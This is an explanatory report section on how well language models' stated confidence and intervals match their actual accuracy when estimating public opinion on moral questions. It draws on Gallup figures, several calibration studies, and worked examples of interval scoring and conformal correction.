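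The comparison is closer in the United States. GPT-4.1's error for Americans was about 8 points on family values, while Americans' average guess missed by 3 points on Ipsos's three moral questions. A single American might do worse than the model. If individual guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the example above, a typical guess would miss by about 16 points. These comparisons are rough because the questions and years differ, and Ipsos may have picked the most striking results for its summary.

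## Is the models' stated uncertainty calibrated?

Models' stated uncertainty is mostly not calibrated. In the test closest to public opinion, the ranges models gave as 95% certain contained the true figure at most 44% of the time. Models' confidence ratings contain some information, but in what seems to be the only study of such ratings for estimates of public opinion, they tracked how much people disagreed more reliably than how far off the model's estimate was. No one seems to have published a test of the ranges models give for moral acceptance or for any other opinion poll result.

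### Disagreement among people and doubt about the figure

An estimate of the share of people who accept a practice can have little uncertainty even when opinion is widely divided. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 49% called abortion morally acceptable and 41% morally wrong, but a model that has learned Gallup's yearly results should be off by only a few points. Conversely, a model may be unable to tell whether 3% or 15% of people in a country accept a practice that nearly everyone there condemns, if no pollster has asked about it.

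If a model estimates that 49% of people find a practice morally acceptable, the user needs to know whether the true figure might be 35%. Reporting low confidence because opinion is divided doesn't help, since the estimate already shows that division.

### What calibration means for a rating, a probability and a range

If a model rates its confidence from 1 to 7, a researcher can check whether its errors get smaller as the ratings rise. The ratings can't be calibrated in the strict sense, because nobody has defined how accurate an estimate rated 5 should be.

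A model can also state the probability that its estimate is within 5 points of the survey figure. If the model is calibrated, 70% of the estimates it gives a 70% probability are that close. Likewise, its 90% intervals contain the survey figure 90% of the time. The percentage of intervals that contain the figure is called the coverage.

Probabilities and intervals can be checked against each other without a survey. If a model's errors are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, its 90% interval should extend $1.645\sigma$ either side of the estimate, and the probability of being within 5 points is

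$$2\Phi\left(\frac{5}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An interval from 65% to 85% implies a $\sigma$ of about 6 points and a probability of about 59%. A model that gives this interval and also claims to be 90% sure of being within 5 points contradicts itself.

Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. If 60% of a model's estimates are within 5 points of the true share, it can state 60% confidence every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell the good estimates from the bad ones. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer. It was still almost perfectly calibrated and ranked right answers above wrong ones far more often than chance. A model that reports low confidence on every contested practice could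 pass the usual tests in the same way. One way to detect this is to give the model a wrong estimate, such as 80% for abortion, and see whether its confidence falls.

Another approach is to ask for the estimate many times and measure how much the replies vary. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) shows that researchers can predict this variation from a model's internal activations, without generating the replies. About 91% of the replies fell within the predicted 90% intervals. But those intervals only describe how much the model's replies vary. A model that always estimates that 67% of people find having a baby outside marriage morally acceptable shows no variation, but its estimate is 9 points above Gallup's 2026 figure.

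### Confidence ratings for family values and moral scenarios

Dillion and colleagues collected the model's confidence ratings, from 1 to 7, in both halves of their study. Only the ratings in the family values half directly concern an estimate of public opinion, because there the model rated its confidence in its estimate of a population's average answer. In the scenario half, it rated its confidence in its own moral verdict.

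The table shows how the model's confidence correlates with people's disagreement and with the model's error in estimating the average. If the confidence ratings are a good guide to accuracy, the correlation with error, in the last column, should be strongly negative.

| Data | Model | Confidence and disagreement | Confidence and error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family values, each question in each country | GPT-4.1 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
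| | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| Family values, 36 questions, countries pooled | GPT-4.1 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.48 | −0.39 |
| Family values, averages for 32 countries | GPT-4.1 | −0.45 | −0.42 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Scenarios, confidence in own rating | GPT-3.5 | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | −0.32 | 0.20 |
| | GPT-5 | −0.44 | −0.02 |

In most rows, the models were less confident where people disagreed more. In every comparison, Llama also tended to be less confident when its error was larger, while GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to its error on individual questions and countries. In the pooled sample, GPT-4.1 tended to be more confident when its error was larger, but that result is based on only 36 questions. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.61, so the true correlation could be close to zero.

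The correlation of −0.22 between Llama's confidence and the size of its errors is real but small, with confidence explaining about 5% of the variation in error size. One extra point of confidence went with an error 0.16 steps smaller, on answer scales that mostly have a handful of options. If the errors are roughly normal, the reported figures imply that Llama's confidence ratings had a standard deviation of only about half a point, so the typical difference between two ratings is a poor guide to which estimate to trust.

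GPT-4.1's confidence ratings were more useful for comparing countries. Its estimates were closer to the survey results in countries where its average confidence was higher. That average may therefore help identify the countries where its estimates are more accurate, even though its rating for a single question in a single country doesn't indicate how accurate that estimate is. A user would have to ask many questions about a country to get the average.

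The results for whole response distributions are mixed too. In the scenario half, GPT-5's percentages were more accurate when its confidence was higher (confidence had a correlation of −0.39 with total variation distance), while GPT-3.5's were less accurate (0.28). GPT-5's confidence ratings may track accuracy here because they reflect disagreement, if percentages are also hardest to estimate for contested scenarios.

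Researchers can ask a model to estimate how much people disagree. GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation of people's answers correlated at 0.53 with the actual standard deviations, compared with −0.44 for its confidence ratings.

### Confidence that barely moves

When Llama answered as individual participants, its average confidence was between 3.89 and 4.19 in every country, although its average error was 65% larger in the worst country than in the best. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that confidence values were similarly clustered when three small open models solved maths problems and stated the probability that they were right. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 50%, and the models also gave high values to wrong answers.

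Wang and colleagues then trained one of the models with a reward that penalised inaccurate confidence. Its average calibration improved, but on a harder test its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, while its confidence was only 9.7% lower. They argue that this kind of training can only reward or penalise confidence values the model produces, and the model almost never produces low ones. Their remedy is to train the model first on examples spread evenly over high and low confidence. Nobody seems to have tried this with estimates of public opinion.

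If confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found this hard-easy effect with a task similar to judging whether an estimate is within 5 points. Eleven models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities from American life tables.

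For the 1-year version, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. They tended to be underconfident on easier versions. The same model could therefore look overconfident when asked whether its estimate was within 1 point of Gallup's figure and underconfident when asked whether it was within 20 points.

On a task about human lifespans, five models marketed as reasoning models were well calibrated on average, with an average confidence of 53.5% and an average chance of being right of 54.2%. Six chat models were overconfident on average, at 66.5% and 52.8%. But the uncertainty in this task comes from how much people's lifespans differ, which life tables describe exactly. That is closer to how much people's opinions differ than to uncertainty about an estimate. A model that knows the life tables can calculate the right probability, but no published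 table gives the error in its estimate of how many people accept divorce.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested language models' confidence intervals on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a power of ten ($10^{13}$ for the pennies), and the models gave a lower and an upper power as their interval. Across small commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, intervals that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time.

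Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level hardly changed how often its intervals contained the answer. They contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence, 59% when it asked for 95% and 64% when it asked for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain this. Suppose a model's training has given it a reasonable distribution of possible answers, but each time it replies it uses only a randomly placed slice of that distribution, containing a proportion $\beta$ of the probability, and treats the slice as the whole. If the prompt asks for an interval with coverage $1-\alpha$, the model gives the middle of its slice, and the actual coverage is

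$$(1-\alpha)\beta$$

With $\beta$ at 0.65, this predicts 59%, 62% and 64% for GPT-4o-mini, roughly what the researchers observed. The model may instead write an interval of about the same width whatever percentage the prompt mentions, a simpler explanation that also fits the results.

The tunnel theory suggests a remedy. The researcher asks for the interval many times, then takes the $\alpha/2$ quantile of all the lower bounds and the $1-\alpha/2$ quantile of all the upper bounds. Under the theory, the position of the lower bound in the full distribution is spread evenly between $\alpha\beta/2$ and $\alpha\beta/2+(1-\beta)$, so its $\alpha/2$ quantile is

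$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{2}+\frac{\alpha}{2}(1-\beta)=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

which is exactly where the lower bound should be, whatever the value of $\beta$. The researchers prove this but report no experiment with it. It also can't help if the model's full distribution is in the wrong place.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models for estimates and 95% intervals on 400 questions about personality, health and jobs. Like questions about moral acceptance, some asked for the share of a population, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious or of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Across models, the intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning made the intervals wider but no more likely,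 on average, to contain the true figure.

Sampling error in the surveys may explain some of the misses. A group of 500 people, the researchers' minimum for some questions, has a margin of error of up to 4.4 points, so a very narrow interval can miss the survey result even if the model's estimate is accurate for the population. But the models also made large errors in one direction. On the American health questions, their median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. An interval around an estimate that far off has to be very wide to contain the true value.

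### Scoring invented intervals on Gallup's list

Suppose two models both estimate Gallup's 2026 figures by repeating the 2025 ones, which come from Gallup and Baptist Standard. The first gives 90% intervals of plus or minus 5 points, and the second gives 90% intervals of plus or minus 8 points.

| Practice | Gallup 2026 | Invented model with narrow intervals | Invented model with wide intervals |
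| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth control | 83% | 85–95%, misses by 2 | 82–98% |
| Divorce | 74% | 70–80% | 67–83% |
| Sex between unmarried people | 65% | 63–73% | 60–76% |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 62% | 59–69% | 56–72% |
| Having a baby outside marriage | 58% | 62–72%, misses by 4 | 59–75%, misses by 1 |
| Gambling | 57% | 58–68%, misses by 1 | 55–71% |
| Wearing animal fur | 57% | 56–66% | 53–69% |
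| The death penalty | 52% | 51–61% | 48–64% |
| Abortion | 49% | 44–54% | 41–57% |
| Changing one's gender | 38% | 35–45% | 32–48% |

The narrow intervals have a coverage of 70% and the wide ones 90%. Coverage alone would reward a model for answering "0% to 100%" every time. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, prevents this by adding the width to a penalty for misses. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ that misses the survey figure by $d$ points, with $d=0$ if it contains the figure, the score is

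$$(U-L)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

and lower is better. For a 90% interval, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each point of a miss costs 20. The narrow intervals have a width of 10 and miss by 7 points in total over ten practices, so they average $10+20\times 0.7=24$. The wide ones average $16+20\times 0.1=18$, and "0% to 100%" scores 100.

The size of the penalty encourages honest intervals. Raising the upper bound by one point always worsens the score by 1, but also improves it by 20 if the survey figure lies above the bound. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. A model gets its best expected score when it leaves a 5% chance that the figure is above the interval and a 5% chance that it is below, as a 90% interval should.

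A model's intervals can also have the right coverage even if their width is unrelated to the size of its errors. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasts, therefore also compares interval width with error size. Both invented models would fail this check because their intervals are equally wide for every practice.

### Correcting intervals with past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on questions with known answers to correct its intervals on new questions. Epstein and colleagues' version can be applied to a 90% interval, using the narrow intervals above as the cases with known answers.

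1. For each practice, calculate how far the survey figure lies outside the interval. If it lies inside, the number is negative and gives the distance to the nearer bound. Having a baby outside marriage gets 4, birth control 2 and divorce −4.
2. Sort the $n$ numbers from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k=\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$. With ten practices, $k$ is 9.9 rounded up to 10, so it is the largest, 4.
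3. Extend every new interval by that amount at both ends. The intervals now reach 9 points either side of the estimate instead of 5.

This works because, if the new practice is like the old ones, its number is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ numbers. The chance that it is among the $k$ smallest is therefore at least $k/(n+1)$, which here is 10/11, or about 91%. The method makes no assumption about why the original intervals were too narrow, but it needs at least 9 known answers for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, $k$ would be larger than $n$.

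On FermiEval, the correction brought every model's coverage close to the target. It also reduced the average interval score by 25% for 90% intervals and 59% for 99% intervals, so the gain in coverage outweighed the extra width.

Hobor and colleagues also reached roughly the intended coverage, but with much wider intervals. Their version divides each error by the width of the model's interval, takes a high quantile $q$ of the results, and replaces the interval with the estimate plus or minus $q$ times the old width. They report that $q$ was typically between 2 and 5 and describe this as widening the intervals 2 to 5 times. But their printed formula makes the new interval $2q$ times as wide as the old one, or 4 to 10 times. An interval of 70% to 80% for divorce would then become at least 40 points wide.

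The corrected intervals may be wide partly because the researchers used few known answers, at most 30 for each model and subject. With 30 answers, $k$ is 30 for a 95% interval, so the largest error alone determines the width of all the corrected intervals.

For moral acceptance, the harder condition to meet is that new practices resemble those used to learn the correction. A researcher who learned it from a year when opinion changed little, such as 2025, would get intervals that are too narrow for 2026, when most of Gallup's figures fell. Errors on American practices may also be a poor guide to errors for Japan.

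### How little 20 practices can prove

A calibrated model's 90% intervals should contain about 18 of the 20 figures on Gallup's list. But a model that scores exactly 18 might not be calibrated. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods of putting a confidence interval around a proportion from a small sample. One of them, the Wilson interval, is

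$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed proportion and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 out of 20, it runs from 70% to 97%.

Suppose a researcher asks a model for 90% intervals on 20 figures and calls it overconfident if 15 or fewer of the intervals contain the true figure. A calibrated model would fail this test about 4% of the time. A model whose intervals contain the true figure 75% of the time is overconfident, but it would pass 41% of the time. The test would almost always catch overconfidence as severe as Hobor and colleagues found, since a model whose intervals contain the true figure 44% of the time would pass only about once in 900 attempts.

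These calculations treat the 20 practices as independent, which practices from a single poll are not. If hits and misses have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, $n$ practices are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.2, 20 practices are worth about four. Measuring a coverage of 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 independent questions, so a researcher would need several surveys, countries and years.

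### What an honest interval must include

A model's 90% interval for a Gallup result has to allow for the poll's sampling error. The poll's margin of error is 5 points at 95% confidence, which corresponds to 4.2 points at 90%. When opinion on a practice is fairly evenly split, a 90% interval that extends less than about 4 points either side of the model's estimate is therefore too narrow, unless the poll's result was in its training data or prompt.

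Opinion may also have changed since the latest poll the model learned about. Gallup's figures for gay or lesbian relations suggest how much change to allow for, although the wording changed in some early years. Between 2001 and 2026, the figure changed by at most 5 points from one year to the next in 23 of 25 cases. The exceptions were a rise from 38% to 44% in 2003 and a fall from 71% to 64% in 2023. Over five years, the figure changed by at most 5 points in only 8 of 21 cases, and an interval would have needed to extend 11 points either side of the earlier figure to contain the later one in 19 cases.

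A model's interval should be wider for some practices than for others. Gallup finds that acceptance has risen over the long run for all six practices it groups under sex and marriage except extramarital affairs. The interval for affairs can therefore be narrower, and most of it should lie above the estimate because acceptance is so low.

If the model has not memorized a recent poll, its own error matters more than either of these. An average error of 10 points, which is typical of GPT-4.1's estimates for individual countries on family values, implies a 90% interval of about 20 points on either side of the estimate if the errors are roughly normal. A researcher could narrow the interval for some questions by predicting the error from the question and the group, as Gong and colleagues did for policy polls.

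Pollsters' margins of error also leave out bias in who responds, which can be severe. In *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026), intervals based on survey data alone, with no correction for bias, contained the true turnout at most 6% of the time, even when they were meant to contain it 90% of the time.

If a user doesn't name a survey when asking what share of Americans accept a practice, the model's interval must also allow for differences in question wording. Gallup's acceptance shares differ by an average of 5 points from Pew's combined shares for "acceptable" and "not a moral issue", and that gap alone requires a margin of about 10 points on either side. For ending life with a doctor's help, the interval would have to run from 34% to 63%. A model would give the user more information by stating the Gallup and Pew figures separately, each with its own question and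 a much narrower interval.
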